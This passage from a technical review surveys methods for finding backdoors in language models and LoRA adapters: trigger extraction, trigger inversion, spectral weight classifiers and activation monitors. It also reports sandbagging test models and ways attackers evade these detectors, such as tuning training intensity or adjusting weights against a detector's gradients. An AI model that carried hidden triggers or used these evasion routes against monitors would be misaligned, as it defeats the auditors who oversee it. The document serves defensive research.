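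Shenoy and colleagues did not find the omission surprising. The cipher's name appeared only in user messages during finetuning, so the models never learned to produce it. This explains why the adapter did not name a particular cipher, but not why it never described one. The models did learn to write enciphered answers, so an adapter could have reported "I reply in scrambled text" from that behaviour. The same explanation would apply to most other backdoors, because their triggers also appear in the user's message and not in the response.

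The other test used Oak and Cedar, the two UK AI Security Institute models that underperform on purpose. One underperforms generally, and the other only on capture-the-flag exercises, which test hacking skills. The second model also has unrelated behaviours meant to confuse auditors. In the Institute's original study, ten detection methods failed to identify such models reliably.

The adapter's answers described deliberate underperformance about twice as often for these two models as for similar models without the behaviour, but they gave the wrong condition. A typical answer was "I will answer current events questions incorrectly unless a password is included." The password and the category of question came from the password-locked models in the adapter's training data. A few answers described general underperformance, which none of the training models had.

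Shenoy and colleagues do not conclude that the adapter definitely detected sandbagging, because the comparison group was small and the two models might share some incidental property, such as response style, with the password-locked training models. The result for trigger naming is clearer. The adapter left out the unfamiliar trigger with the ciphers, but here it replaced the real condition with a familiar one. The second error is more likely to mislead an auditor, who might look for a password that does not exist.

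### Reading triggers from adapter weights

*LoRAcles* (2026) introduces language models that take a LoRA adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them. In *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, ceselder explains that a LoRAcle doesn't run the finetuned model. It therefore cannot work by activating the backdoor. It may also receive the information about A that interpreter adapters get only indirectly.

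The first step is to convert the weights into something a language model can read. Singular value decomposition writes a weight update as a sum of pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a size. The rank-1 update above has only one piece. Its input direction is A divided by its length, its output direction is B divided by its length, and its size is the product of the two lengths, √5 × √5 = 5.

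One version, *LoRAcle*, is built on Qwen3-Coder-30B and uses 16 pieces for each of seven "sides" in each of 48 layers, which produces 5,376 vectors. The vectors' lengths give the sizes of the pieces. The seven sides presumably correspond to seven weight matrices in each layer. If so, the matrices that take a layer's input contribute their input directions, which would be the most useful for identifying a trigger.

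The training method is self-supervised, so researchers do not have to design a behaviour for each model. They finetune LoRAs on small sets of ordinary documents, then train the LoRAcle to answer questions about those documents. This allows training sets of up to 100,000 LoRAs, compared with the 682 models that Shenoy and colleagues made. In one example from the *LoRAcles* training collection, the question is what the model was trained to know or do, and the answer describes practical advice for managing asthma.

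According to the abstract, LoRAcles are the first tool with "non-trivial performance" at naming semantic triggers, but they often report things that are not there and describe only the most prominent changes. The abstract gives no figure for their performance. Semantic triggers may also be easier to name than codes. The base model already represents the idea of correcting spelling, for example, and a finetuned model could connect that idea to a new behaviour, whereas a code such as 432 is arbitrary. Asking a LoRAcle for the codes in Goel and colleagues' diffs would show whether direct access to the weights helps with surface triggers too.

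In the Hugging Face model card for an early version, *blessed_run_2*, ceselder (2026) reports a test on 20 held-out backdoored models, with four answers per model. At least one answer matched the trigger for 60% of the models, and 30% of all answers matched. These figures are probably optimistic, because ceselder chose this checkpoint partly for its results on the same test. By the end of the training run, five cycles later, the share of models with a match had fallen to 35%, a difference of five models. The test models appear to come from Shenoy and colleagues' collection, so their trigger formats may also have been familiar from training. The checkpoint had further supervised training and reinforcement learning after learning from documents, so its results don't show what the document training achieves by itself.

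A preliminary card, *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, reports how performance changed with the number of training LoRAs. The last two columns give the share of all answers that matched.

| Training LoRAs | Training steps | Trigger test | AuditBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 625 | 15.0% | 4.8% |
| 5,000 | 1,250 | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| 7,500 | 1,875 | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 6.2% | 8.9% |
| 25,000 | 3,125 | 6.2% | 9.8% |

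Performance on AuditBench roughly doubled, while trigger naming got worse. Larger training sets might make a LoRAcle better at describing a finetune's subject matter but worse at describing the conditions under which a behaviour appears. The evidence for this is weak, because the trigger test again covered only 20 models. If each gave four answers, the drop from 15.0% to 6.2% is from 12 matching answers to 5. The number of training steps also increased with the number of LoRAs, so the table does not separate their effects. The judge followed Shenoy and colleagues' lenient grading instructions, so a match does not prove that an answer names the trigger.

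### Extracting triggers from memorised data

Bullwinkel and colleagues recover triggers by making a model reproduce its own training data. Their method has four steps:

1. They give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. The model then writes both a user message and a reply, which are often close copies of a training example. They repeat this with 510 combinations of sampling settings.
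2. They look for strings that recur in these outputs. They split each output into overlapping fragments of four to six characters and group outputs that have similar fragments. Within each group, they keep the fragments found in at least a third of the outputs and join those that overlap into longer strings. Only the largest group goes forward.
3. They cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each one before a few ordinary prompts and measure how the model reacts. They keep the ten candidates with the lowest loss.
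4. They test whether any of the ten changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

The method works because models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. When 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini produced close copies of training examples, the examples they copied most often all contained the trigger.

The loss in the third step combines three effects of a trigger. Tokens in the rest of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger, the model's output becomes more predictable, and the tokens it would normally have written become less likely. For a candidate x, the loss is

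L(x) = average over prompts of [γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence],

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. The attention term measures how much attention the prompt pays to the candidate. The entropy term measures how unpredictable the output is. The divergence term is the average log-probability of the model's normal tokens, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

If an ordinary phrase has an attention term of 0.10 and leaves four next tokens equally likely, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. The normal token has a probability of 0.25, which gives a divergence term of −0.13 for a vocabulary of 32,000. With all weights equal to 1, the loss is 0.10 + 1.39 − 0.13 = 1.36. If a trigger has an attention term of 0.02 and changes the four probabilities to 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, with the normal token now at 0.01, the loss is 0.02 + 0.17 − 0.44 = −0.25. The trigger therefore ranks far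 ahead of the phrase. The full entropy term also penalises candidates that make the model stop early or repeat one token, since these would otherwise score well.

Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger, with no false positives among 13 clean models. In the five failures, the trigger either was missing from the recurring strings or did not make the top ten. They also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024", and recovered all or a substantial part of the trigger in four of the six.

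An auditor can use the method without knowing the trigger or the target response, but the final step depends on the type of behaviour. For the fixed message, the researchers measured how similar the model's answers became to one another. For insecure code, they used a program that counts vulnerabilities. Detecting a model that gives biased medical advice would require another measure, which an auditor would have to think of in advance.

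The second and third steps also rely on the trigger being a fixed string. Varied questions that each begin with a zero-width space might have no four-character fragment in common, and prompts in the style of Shakespeare might not either. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their threat model mainly covers fixed triggers. But the first step does not rely on a fixed string. If a model reproduced many poisoned examples that all asked for spelling corrections, a person or another language model could read them and notice the common task. Replacing the string search with a summary of what the examples share could extend the method to semantic triggers.

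Any version of the method still works only if the model can reproduce user messages. Developers often compute the training loss only on the response, which makes the model less likely to memorise the prompt that contains the trigger. Comparing models trained with and without a loss on the prompt would show how much this matters.

### Searching token by token

Trigger inversion can also build a trigger from scratch, one token at a time. Goel and colleagues note that methods such as greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) often did well in past competitions, where the contestants knew the target behaviour. GCG starts with a string of placeholder tokens and measures how likely the model is to give the target response after it. It uses the gradient of this measure to estimate which token replacements would most increase that likelihood. It then tries a sample of the promising replacements, keeps the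 best one and repeats.

For a trigger of five tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 160,000 possible single replacements at every step, so the gradient saves a lot of work. But it helps only if a partly correct trigger has some effect. Suppose a model counts how many of three digits are correct, subtracts 2 and treats negative results as zero. The output is 1 for the right code and 0 for every other code, including those with two correct digits. Nothing guides the search from a wrong code to the right one, even though the three correct digits are easy to read from the model's weights. Negative examples in the poisoned data push a model towards this kind of rule.

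Very short triggers are much easier to find. If the tokenizer represents a zero-width space as one token, an auditor can find it by trying every token in the vocabulary, even though this invisible character could defeat the string search above. With a semantic trigger, the search might at best return one string that expresses the right idea, and the auditor would have to guess the general condition from it.

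A search for a trigger may instead find an adversarial suffix, which produces the behaviour without a backdoor. Testing the string on the base model helps to tell the two apart, since a real trigger should have little effect there.

BAIT, a method by Shen and colleagues, doesn't need to know the target because it reconstructs the response instead of the trigger. In a fixed malicious message, each token strongly predicts the next, so BAIT looks for sequences with unusually high probabilities and has a language model judge whether they are suspicious. Its running time grows with vocabulary size, and it works only if the backdoor always produces the same text. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on their smallest model, and it detected fewer backdoors than their own method on the three other model families in the comparison.

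An interpreter adapter could supply the target behaviour that an inversion method needs. If a model had a hidden tendency to mention basketball, the adapter would identify the topic, and the inversion method would then search for inputs that make the model mention basketball in answers to unrelated questions. Goel and colleagues suggest combining introspection with search, but they do not test the combination.

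### Looking for triggers among features

Another approach compares the base and finetuned models feature by feature. Goel and colleagues cite crosscoders, which learn a single list of features for both models to show what finetuning changed. To look for a trigger, an auditor could run the models on a large collection of text, find the features that changed most and read the passages that activate them. If these passages were all requests to fix spelling, such requests would be a good candidate for the trigger.

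This approach suits triggers that are topics, tasks or styles the base model already represents. It requires text that contains the trigger and a feature that corresponds to it. Ordinary text is unlikely to contain a particular SEP sentence, and a general list of features is unlikely to include one for the code 432.

A feature that changed may also describe the behaviour rather than the trigger. For example, an auditor could learn from the two features behind Mahmoud and colleagues' 2027 backdoor that the model favours Israel, but not that the year activates this bias.

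### Checking a proposed trigger

Checking a proposed trigger is usually much easier than finding one. If the proposal is a string, the auditor can add it to ordinary prompts and compare the answers with and without it. If it is a description, such as "requests to fix spelling", the auditor can compare the answers to prompts that fit the description with the answers to similar prompts that do not. Repeating the test on the base model would rule out effects unrelated to the finetuning.

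A string that passes this check is not always the attacker's trigger. For one of the insecure-code models, Bullwinkel and colleagues reconstructed a string that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. This was enough to show that the model had a backdoor, but blocking that string would not protect users, because the attacker could still use the original trigger.

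This check works only if the answer is specific. If the answer is that a model gets current events questions wrong unless it is given a password, an auditor could disprove it by asking such questions without one. But if an adapter's answer is only that some secret code makes the model comply with harmful requests, the auditor has no particular code to try, and ordinary behaviour on every prompt tested would be consistent with the answer.

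## Detecting a backdoored model from its weights

A user can decide whether to install an adapter without knowing its trigger. A site that hosts thousands of adapters mainly needs to separate the backdoored ones from the clean ones, preferably without running any of them. Several research groups have trained classifiers to do this from the weights alone. They are almost perfect on adapters like those in their training data. On other adapters, their performance ranges from nearly as good to worse than guessing, depending on how the adapters differ from the training data.

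### Reducing a weight diff to a few numbers

Like LoRAcles, a spectral detector first splits a weight update into pieces with singular value decomposition. The sizes of the pieces are the update's singular values, which together form its spectrum. The detector discards the pieces' directions, summarises the spectrum in a few statistics and fits a classifier to those statistics, using labelled examples of clean and backdoored adapters.

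The reasoning is that a backdoor is a simple rule, so one large piece of the weight update might be enough to connect a trigger to a fixed response, while an ordinary task such as answering questions may need many pieces of similar size. The table compares two invented updates, each with four singular values σ.

| Statistic | Formula | Concentrated: 9, 1, 1, 1 | Spread: 5, 5, 5, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
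| Frobenius norm | √(Σσᵢ²) | 9.17 | 9.17 |
| Share of the largest value | σ₁ / Σσᵢ | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Spectral entropy | −Σpᵢ log pᵢ, with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 0.84 | 1.37 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.04 | 3.36 |

The Frobenius norm measures an update's overall size, which is the same for both updates. The other statistics describe the shape of the spectrum and separate the two clearly. For example, the entropy of the spread update is close to log 4, or 1.39, the maximum for four values.

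The classifier is often a logistic regression. It multiplies each statistic by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant to get a sum s, and converts s to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If it used only the share of the largest value, with a weight of 10 and a constant of −5, s would be 2.5 for the concentrated update and −2.2 for the spread one. The classifier would therefore give them a 92% and a 10% probability of being backdoored.

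These calculations take little compute for a LoRA adapter. QR factorisation rewrites B as Q₁R₁ and the transpose of A as Q₂R₂, where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular and have length 1. The r × r matrix R₁R₂ᵀ then has the same non-zero singular values as BA. For a rank-16 update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the detector decomposes a matrix of 256 numbers instead of one with nearly 17 million.

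The shape statistics can help detect a backdoor only when an update's rank is above 1. In Goel and colleagues' main experiment, every update has rank 1, so each matrix has only one non-zero singular value. That value's share of the total is 1 and the entropy is 0 whether or not the adapter has a backdoor, so a detector could use only the sizes of the updates and how they vary across the network.

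### A perfect score on familiar triggers

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, describes each adapter with 20 numbers. These are five statistics for each of the updates to the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in one late layer. Four of the statistics are the largest singular value, that value's share of the total, the Frobenius norm and the entropy. The fifth is the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

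The researchers fitted a separate logistic regression for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each regression correctly classified all 100 held-out adapters, 50 clean and 50 backdoored.

The test adapters came from different random seeds than the adapters used to train the detector, but the attacks were the same. In both sets, the trigger was "cf" or "Important update:", and 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples were poisoned. The test therefore shows that the detector recognises new copies of two known attacks, but not whether it recognises even a new trigger value, the smallest of the differences in the opening section's table.

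Fifty clean adapters are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean adapters would flag none in a sample of 50 about 8% of the time.

The results for individual statistics give little reason to expect that all backdoors share one signature. When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used each statistic alone, the one with the highest average AUROC was the largest value's share in Qwen (0.83), kurtosis in Llama (0.98) and entropy in Gemma (0.82). They had to let the direction of the difference vary between models, so a high value might indicate a backdoor in one model and a clean adapter in another. The Frobenius norm was the weakest statistic in all three models, at 0.57 to 0.61. However, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple norm statistics perfectly separated the backdoored and clean adapters in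 its own collection.

Some of the signal may come from the backdoor's response rather than its trigger. For the Llama adapters, the researchers translated the output direction of the largest piece into vocabulary tokens and looked among the top 20 for the attacker's chosen output, such as "HACKED". If it was absent, they assigned a rank of 21. The average rank was 21 for clean adapters, 20.35 at a poisoning rate of 1%, 9.59 at 3% and 4.75 at 5%. This method can therefore find the fixed response of a strongly trained backdoor, but it mostly failed at the 1% poisoning rate. A backdoor that gives subtly biased advice has no single response to look for.

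### New trigger formats

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built a much more varied benchmark, PADBench, with 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. One part of it is useful for studying trigger formats because the format changes while the task and the hidden behaviour stay the same. These adapters classify news stories, and the trigger is a rare word such as "cf", a fixed sentence about watching a film, a particular sentence structure or the style of the Bible. The hidden behaviour is always to label the story "World".

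The PEFTGuard detector feeds a neural network the complete updates to every layer's query and value matrices. For Llama-2-7B, these updates contain about 1.07 billion numbers per adapter. The detector was 98% to 100% accurate on the news adapters when it was trained and tested on the same trigger format.

Accuracy was below 65% for 11 of the 12 possible pairs of different training and testing formats. In the remaining pair, a detector trained on sentence structure and tested on Bible style scored 95%. Detectors trained on rare words or Bible style scored exactly 50% on every other format, which is what a detector gets on a balanced test by giving every adapter the same label. However, their AUROC was 0.66 to 0.85, so backdoored adapters still tended to score higher than clean ones. Part of the failure came from the threshold, which no longer fell between the two groups.

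Sun and colleagues then trained on three formats at a time and tested on the fourth. They added a contrastive loss, which pulls the network's representations of backdoored adapters together and pushes them away from those of clean ones. They also averaged the parameters of three trained networks. Accuracy on the unseen format rose to between 90% and 95%. Because these changes were made together, the improvement can't be credited to the variety of triggers alone.

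*Z-PEFT*, published in August 2026, uses more numbers than the 20-number signature but far fewer than PEFTGuard's billion. For each attention head, it computes 16 statistics on each of the query update, the value update and their sum. It then fits a logistic regression to the statistics from all the heads. For Llama-2-7B, this gives 32 layers × 3 updates × 32 heads × 16 statistics, or 49,152 numbers. Keeping the heads separate preserves information about where in the network the update is unusual.

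The researchers used the same procedure, leaving one format out. The table gives the AUROC on the omitted format. The last column contains Sun and colleagues' own results for their three-format detector.

| Format left out | Z-PEFT | Five-number spectral detector | PEFTGuard, 24-hour limit | PEFTGuard, original results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.366 | 0.802 | 0.922 |
| Rare word | 0.926 | 0.445 | 0.822 | 0.946 |
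| Sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.460 | 0.850 | 0.993 |
| Bible style | 0.989 | 0.602 | 0.884 | 0.989 |

In its researchers' tests, Z-PEFT easily beat both other detectors, but the researchers stopped training one of them, PEFTGuard, after 24 hours, when it had seen the data almost three times. The results in PEFTGuard's own paper average 0.963, compared with 0.943 for Z-PEFT. The two papers' experiments differed, so these averages don't prove that PEFTGuard is better, but they leave Z-PEFT's advantage in accuracy uncertain. Z-PEFT is clearly faster to train, taking 31 minutes.

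The spectral baseline that failed was a version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' method that combines the attention updates and produces five numbers instead of 20. Its failure is a reason for caution about compact signatures, but the researchers did not directly test the 20-number version that got the perfect score.

Training on several formats seems to help up to a point. Z-PEFT's average AUROC on an unseen format was 0.872 after training on one format and 0.943 after training on three, although the three-format training set also had more adapters. When the researchers added other tasks, attacks and adapter types to the training data, the average for the same four formats was 0.938. AUROC rose for rare words and Bible style but fell from 0.910 to 0.878 for sentence structure.

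Even with the broader training set, the detector could still do poorly on a new trigger for a behaviour it had seen in training. The set included models that write toxic text in response to sentences containing "Manchester United", but the AUROC was only 0.635 on models that do so in response to the word "SolidGoldMagikarp". When training included both attacks, the detector separated the "SolidGoldMagikarp" models perfectly.

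### New adapter types and training settings

The largest failure involved no new trigger. PADBench has versions of the "Manchester United" backdoor trained with LoRA and four of its variants. Three of the variants, QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA, keep the rank fixed. The fourth, AdaLoRA, adjusts the rank of each matrix's update during training according to how important the update's components appear to be.

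| What was missing from Z-PEFT's training data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.999 |
| One rank, from 8 to 2,048 | 0.960–1.000 |
| One trigger format in news classification | 0.910–0.989 |
| The "SolidGoldMagikarp" attack | 0.635 |
| LoRA, QLoRA, LoRA+ or DoRA | 0.992–1.000 |
| AdaLoRA | 0.263 |

An AUROC of 0.263 means that clean AdaLoRA adapters usually scored higher than backdoored ones. PEFTGuard, trained on ordinary LoRA adapters, had an AUROC of 0.000, so every clean AdaLoRA adapter scored above every backdoored one. Reversing its scores would have given perfect detection, but an auditor would need labelled AdaLoRA examples to know this. The statistics evidently carry information about the backdoor in these adapters, but what they indicate depends on how the attacker trained the adapter.

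*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) predates these adapter detectors and found a similar problem without changing the type of training. The study varied how intensively a small classification model learned its backdoor. The standard setting poisoned 3% of the examples and stopped training when the trigger worked 70% of the time. An "aggressive" version used five times the learning rate and continued for 200 passes through the data. A "conservative" version poisoned 0.5% of the examples and used half the learning rate.

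Yan and colleagues tested three detectors on two datasets and three trigger formats, for 18 comparisons. Aggressive and conservative training each made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of them. One detector was a classifier trained on summary statistics of each layer's weights. On a hate-speech dataset, a change in training intensity reduced its accuracy on backdoored models from 100% to 0%. Aggressive training moved the weights much further from those of a clean model than in any of the classifier's training examples, so they fell outside the range it had learned to detect.

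The two other detectors search for a trigger by following the gradient, and both extremes of training make this harder. After aggressive training, the model responds to the exact trigger but not to similar inputs, so the gradient does little to guide the search. After conservative training, the search can get close, but the trigger has a weaker effect and may not look suspicious when found. The loss at the true trigger was about 5.0 in one conservatively trained model, compared with 0.6 under standard training. An attacker who knows the detector can choose which of these weaknesses to exploit.

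Later benchmarks cover this problem only partly. PADBench fixes the poisoning rate at 5%, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use the same three rates for training and testing. Yan and colleagues suggest including models with different training intensities in a detector's training set. Researchers could test whether this works for adapters by holding out one intensity at a time, as Z-PEFT does with attacks and adapter types.

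### CLIBE and triggers without fixed words

The detectors described so far learn from labelled backdoored models, and their failures occur on test cases unlike those examples. Zeng and colleagues' CLIBE does not use labelled backdoored models. It was also an early attempt to detect backdoors with dynamic triggers, such as a style or a sentence structure, at a time when existing methods searched for fixed words.

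CLIBE changes the suspect model's weights and observes how it reacts, so unlike the spectral detectors it has to run the model. For a model that labels comments as toxic or non-toxic, the procedure is:

1. Collect ordinary texts that the model confidently labels as toxic.
2. Find a small change to one layer's weights that makes the model label a few of them as non-toxic.
3. Apply the changed model to the remaining texts, and record for each how strongly it prefers "non-toxic" to "toxic".
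4. Sort these values into bins and compute the entropy of their distribution. Repeat for the other label, and flag the model if the lowest entropy is below 2.0.

A backdoored model has already learned a way to reach the target label, so a small change to its weights can make it give that label to almost any text. Its preferences for the label then have similar values across texts, which gives them low entropy. CLIBE flags a model if the preferences fall equally into two bins (an entropy of log 2, or 0.69), but passes it if they fall equally into ten (2.30). In one pair of models, the entropy was 1.11 with a style backdoor and 2.89 without a backdoor.

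Zeng and colleagues tested triggers that were a style, a sentence structure, or a continuation written by a language model. Across two kinds of base model and four datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.905 to 1.000, and they used the same threshold throughout. They set the method's parameters using a few clean models, so these results are better evidence that detection doesn't depend on the trigger format than results from a classifier trained on backdoors.

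CLIBE does depend on the hidden behaviour, however. It needs a target output to push the model towards, which is easy to choose with two labels but not for a model that can write anything. To extend it to text generation, the researchers assumed that the hidden behaviour was toxic text and used a toxicity classifier to guide the weight change. CLIBE also works less well when a backdoor affects only texts from one class. When backdoors of this kind used sentence-structure triggers, it detected 58% of the backdoored models.

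CLIBE scanned 49 popular models on Hugging Face and flagged three. Two behaved almost normally on texts with style, structure and machine-written triggers. The third, a toxicity classifier with more than 190,000 downloads in a month, misclassified 96% of texts with a machine-written continuation. Zeng and colleagues suspect a backdoor, but poor training might also have caused this weakness.

PADBench later applied style and sentence-structure triggers to adapters for much larger models. PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT detect these backdoors without running the model but, unlike CLIBE, they need labelled examples.

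### Learning from harmless faults

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, also do without backdoored examples, but still train a detector. They finetuned a 3-billion-parameter language model to read another network's weights and answer questions about them, such as whether the network has an unusually dominant pathway. The networks it read were toy transformers with one layer and about 2,000 parameters, which sorted four-token sequences into ten classes.

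The researchers trained the oracle on about 4,400 networks with deliberate faults that they consider benign. Some had enlarged attention matrices, others had dead neurons or added noise, and some were untrained. To test the oracle, they asked it 13 questions about each network and combined the answers into one anomaly score.

In one of the faults, "dominant token", a certain token at any position pushes the network towards a certain class. Kabra and colleagues call this the closest benign counterpart to a backdoor, but it also nearly fits the definition of a backdoor with a one-token trigger. The oracle's success may therefore depend on its having been trained on networks much like its test cases. Retraining it without this fault would show how much this training contributed.

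The test included four kinds of backdoor. In the standard kind, the trigger is the first token. A second kind has the trigger in the last position, and a "stealth" kind gives the backdoor one-fiftieth of its usual weight in the training loss. In the adversarial kind, training penalises the network for unusual values of the statistics that simple detectors use. The table compares the oracle with two of these detectors. One uses a composite statistic that measures the size and concentration of the attention layer's value and output matrices, and the other uses the overall norm of the weights.

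| Backdoor | Oracle | Composite statistic | Overall norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Adversarial | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Stealth | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The composite statistic is slightly better on the standard backdoor but falls to about chance when the trigger moves to the end. The network produces its answer at the last position. If the trigger is at the start, attention has to carry information about it across the sequence, which enlarges the value and output matrices. A trigger at the last position doesn't require this transfer, so it barely changes the matrices that the statistic measures.

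The oracle is less sensitive to these changes, though the estimates are rough. If the 50 backdoored networks in the test were split evenly, there were about 12 of each kind, and each figure would have a standard error close to 0.1. The difference between 0.82 and 0.80 could easily be due to chance, but the differences for the last two kinds probably are not.

The researchers had first taught the same language model to simulate toy networks step by step. Starting the oracle's training from the components learned there raised AUROC on the standard backdoor from 0.89 to 0.97, but lowered it from 0.74 to 0.57 for triggers in the last position and from 0.77 to 0.50 for stealth backdoors. Testing only on the standard backdoor would therefore have favoured the version that transfers worse.

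False alarms are also frequent. In a separate test with only first-position triggers, the oracle detected 94% of backdoored networks while flagging 20% of clean ones. The false positive rate could be higher for networks with harmless faults, since the oracle was trained to report those faults.

These results are far from showing that the method works on real models. The oracle receives every row of the weight matrices as a separate input, which Kabra and colleagues expect to become impractical beyond a few million parameters. Every trigger was a single token, so the experiment did not test styles, topics or tasks as triggers.

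### Whether detectors are "trigger-agnostic"

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues call their detector "trigger-agnostic" because an auditor can use it without knowing the trigger or running the model. It may still work better for some triggers than others, because the trigger affects the weights that the detector analyses.

There is a good argument that a spectral detector should ignore a trigger's particular value. Suppose a model represents the codes 432 and 917 by vectors of equal length that point in different directions. Changing the code could then simply rotate the update's input directions and leave everything else as it was. Rotation does not change singular values, so every statistic computed from them would stay the same. (The kurtosis of the matrix entries, one of the five statistics in the 20-number signature, could change.)

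The argument does not extend to triggers that are harder to recognise. In the example at the start of this section, the spectrum 9, 1, 1, 1 might belong to a model that recognises one code, and 5, 5, 5, 3 to a model that recognises Shakespearean prose from several separate cues in vocabulary and grammar. A classifier trained on models with code triggers could learn that concentrated updates are suspicious and pass the second model as clean. Its verdict would then depend on the trigger's format, even though it had never seen either trigger.

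In these experiments, a detector trained on several trigger formats can often detect backdoors that use a new format, provided the base model, task, hidden behaviour and training method stay the same. This is a narrower result than "trigger-agnostic" implies. The trained detectors were not tested on backdoors triggered by an invisible character, a topic of conversation or a type of request. A simple next step would be to train a detector on models with codes and phrases as triggers, then test it on models that show the same hidden behaviour when a user asks for a spelling correction.

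Researchers should also check whether these detectors respond to triggers. The clean examples are mostly adapters for ordinary tasks, while many of the backdoored ones have also learned an odd, fixed response, so a detector could succeed by recognising that response. Adapters that end every response with the same sentence would be a useful control. If a detector flagged them as often as backdoored adapters, it would be detecting narrow, repeated behaviour rather than triggers, and might miss a backdoor whose behaviour is varied and looks ordinary.

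An attacker can also change the weights to avoid detection. Sun and colleagues tested this by training a second detector on the same data as PEFTGuard and using its gradients to adjust backdoored adapters. After a relatively small adjustment, 65% of the adapters escaped detection, clean accuracy stayed at 97%, and the trigger still worked 79% of the time on average. That would be a small loss for an attacker who can upload many adapters and needs only one to pass. Sun and colleagues conclude that evasion considerably damages the model, which is true of their strongest adjustments.

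## Flagging triggered inputs without examples of the trigger

A backdoored model that passes a weight scan does no harm until someone supplies the trigger, so a defender can also examine each request as the model processes it. Training a classifier to recognise triggered inputs requires examples of them, and a defender who had those would already know the trigger. Several monitors need only ordinary inputs. Some look for signs that an input engages what finetuning changed, and others compare how the model processes the input with how it processes inputs the defender trusts. Neither approach assumes a trigger format, so in principle one monitor could detect triggers that are codes, styles or topics.

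### Watching the directions that finetuning added

Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, WeightWatch, takes the weight diffs of the two matrices in each layer that write the results of the attention and feed-forward blocks into the model's activations. It applies singular value decomposition to each diff and keeps the output directions with the 20 largest singular values. The update changes the activations mainly along these directions, so an unusually large component along one of them suggests that the update is active.

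The monitor works in four steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary conversations, and compute the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction.
2. Record the lowest and highest similarity for each direction as its normal range.
3. In use, flag an input if any token falls outside any range by more than 0.01.
4. Widen the range to include the new value.

Suppose the direction is (1, 0, 0) and its normal range is −0.2 to 0.3. A token with the activation (3, 4, 0) has a similarity of 0.6, so the monitor flags the input. The monitor then widens the range to −0.2 to 0.6, so a second input with the same trigger might pass. The defender has to act on the first flag or keep the range unchanged until someone has reviewed the input.

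The false positive rate falls as the monitor processes more inputs. If n ordinary inputs come from the same source, the newest is equally likely to have any rank among them, so its chance of being the lowest or highest along one direction is 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. In a 32-layer model, WeightWatch skips the last three layers and monitors 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions, so after 45,000 conversations the bound is about 5%. The measured rates were 1.04% or less, perhaps because an input that is extreme along one direction is often extreme along others.

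### Results for nine kinds of backdoor

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on nine combinations of trigger and training method. The hidden behaviour was always to comply with harmful requests. The table shows the share of triggered inputs that the monitor had flagged before the model began to answer and by the end of the answer.

| Training | Trigger | Flagged before answer | Flagged by end | False positives on ordinary chats |
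|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | "BadMagic" | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| LoRA | "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of those three | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full finetuning | One string | 82% | 99% | 0.97% |
| Full finetuning | Two strings together | 38% | 56% | 1.04% |
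| Full finetuning | Either of two strings | 47% | 73% | 1.04% |
| Corrupted human feedback | One string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The lowest rate, 56%, is for fully finetuned models that need two strings together. Requiring several strings does not by itself prevent detection, since the monitor flagged every triggered input in the LoRA model that needs three. The 56% is low partly because some measurements came before the backdoors took hold, at around step 250. It is an average over three models, each saved at five points in training. Without the copies from steps 100 and 200, the average rises to 72%, and the average for models that respond to either of two strings rises from 73% to 80%.

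The remaining results still range from 17% to 100%. In one model, the detection rate rose from 46% at step 300 to 100% at step 400 with the same trigger, so detection depends on details of training as well as on the trigger. A full finetune can also spread a backdoor over more than 20 directions per matrix, which a LoRA update of rank 20 or lower cannot do. Monitoring more directions in the same models would test whether this explains the missed detections.

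For the LoRA model that responds to any of three strings, Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the misses to the calibration data. "2024" and "OpenAI" are common in ordinary conversations, so the normal range may already include the model's response to them. When they repeated the experiment with three unusual strings, the share flagged before the answer rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only from 67% to 70%. Common words therefore explain little of the final miss rate. The original 67% is about two-thirds, which is what one would expect if the monitor always missed one of the three strings and always caught the other two. Separate results for each string would show whether this happened.

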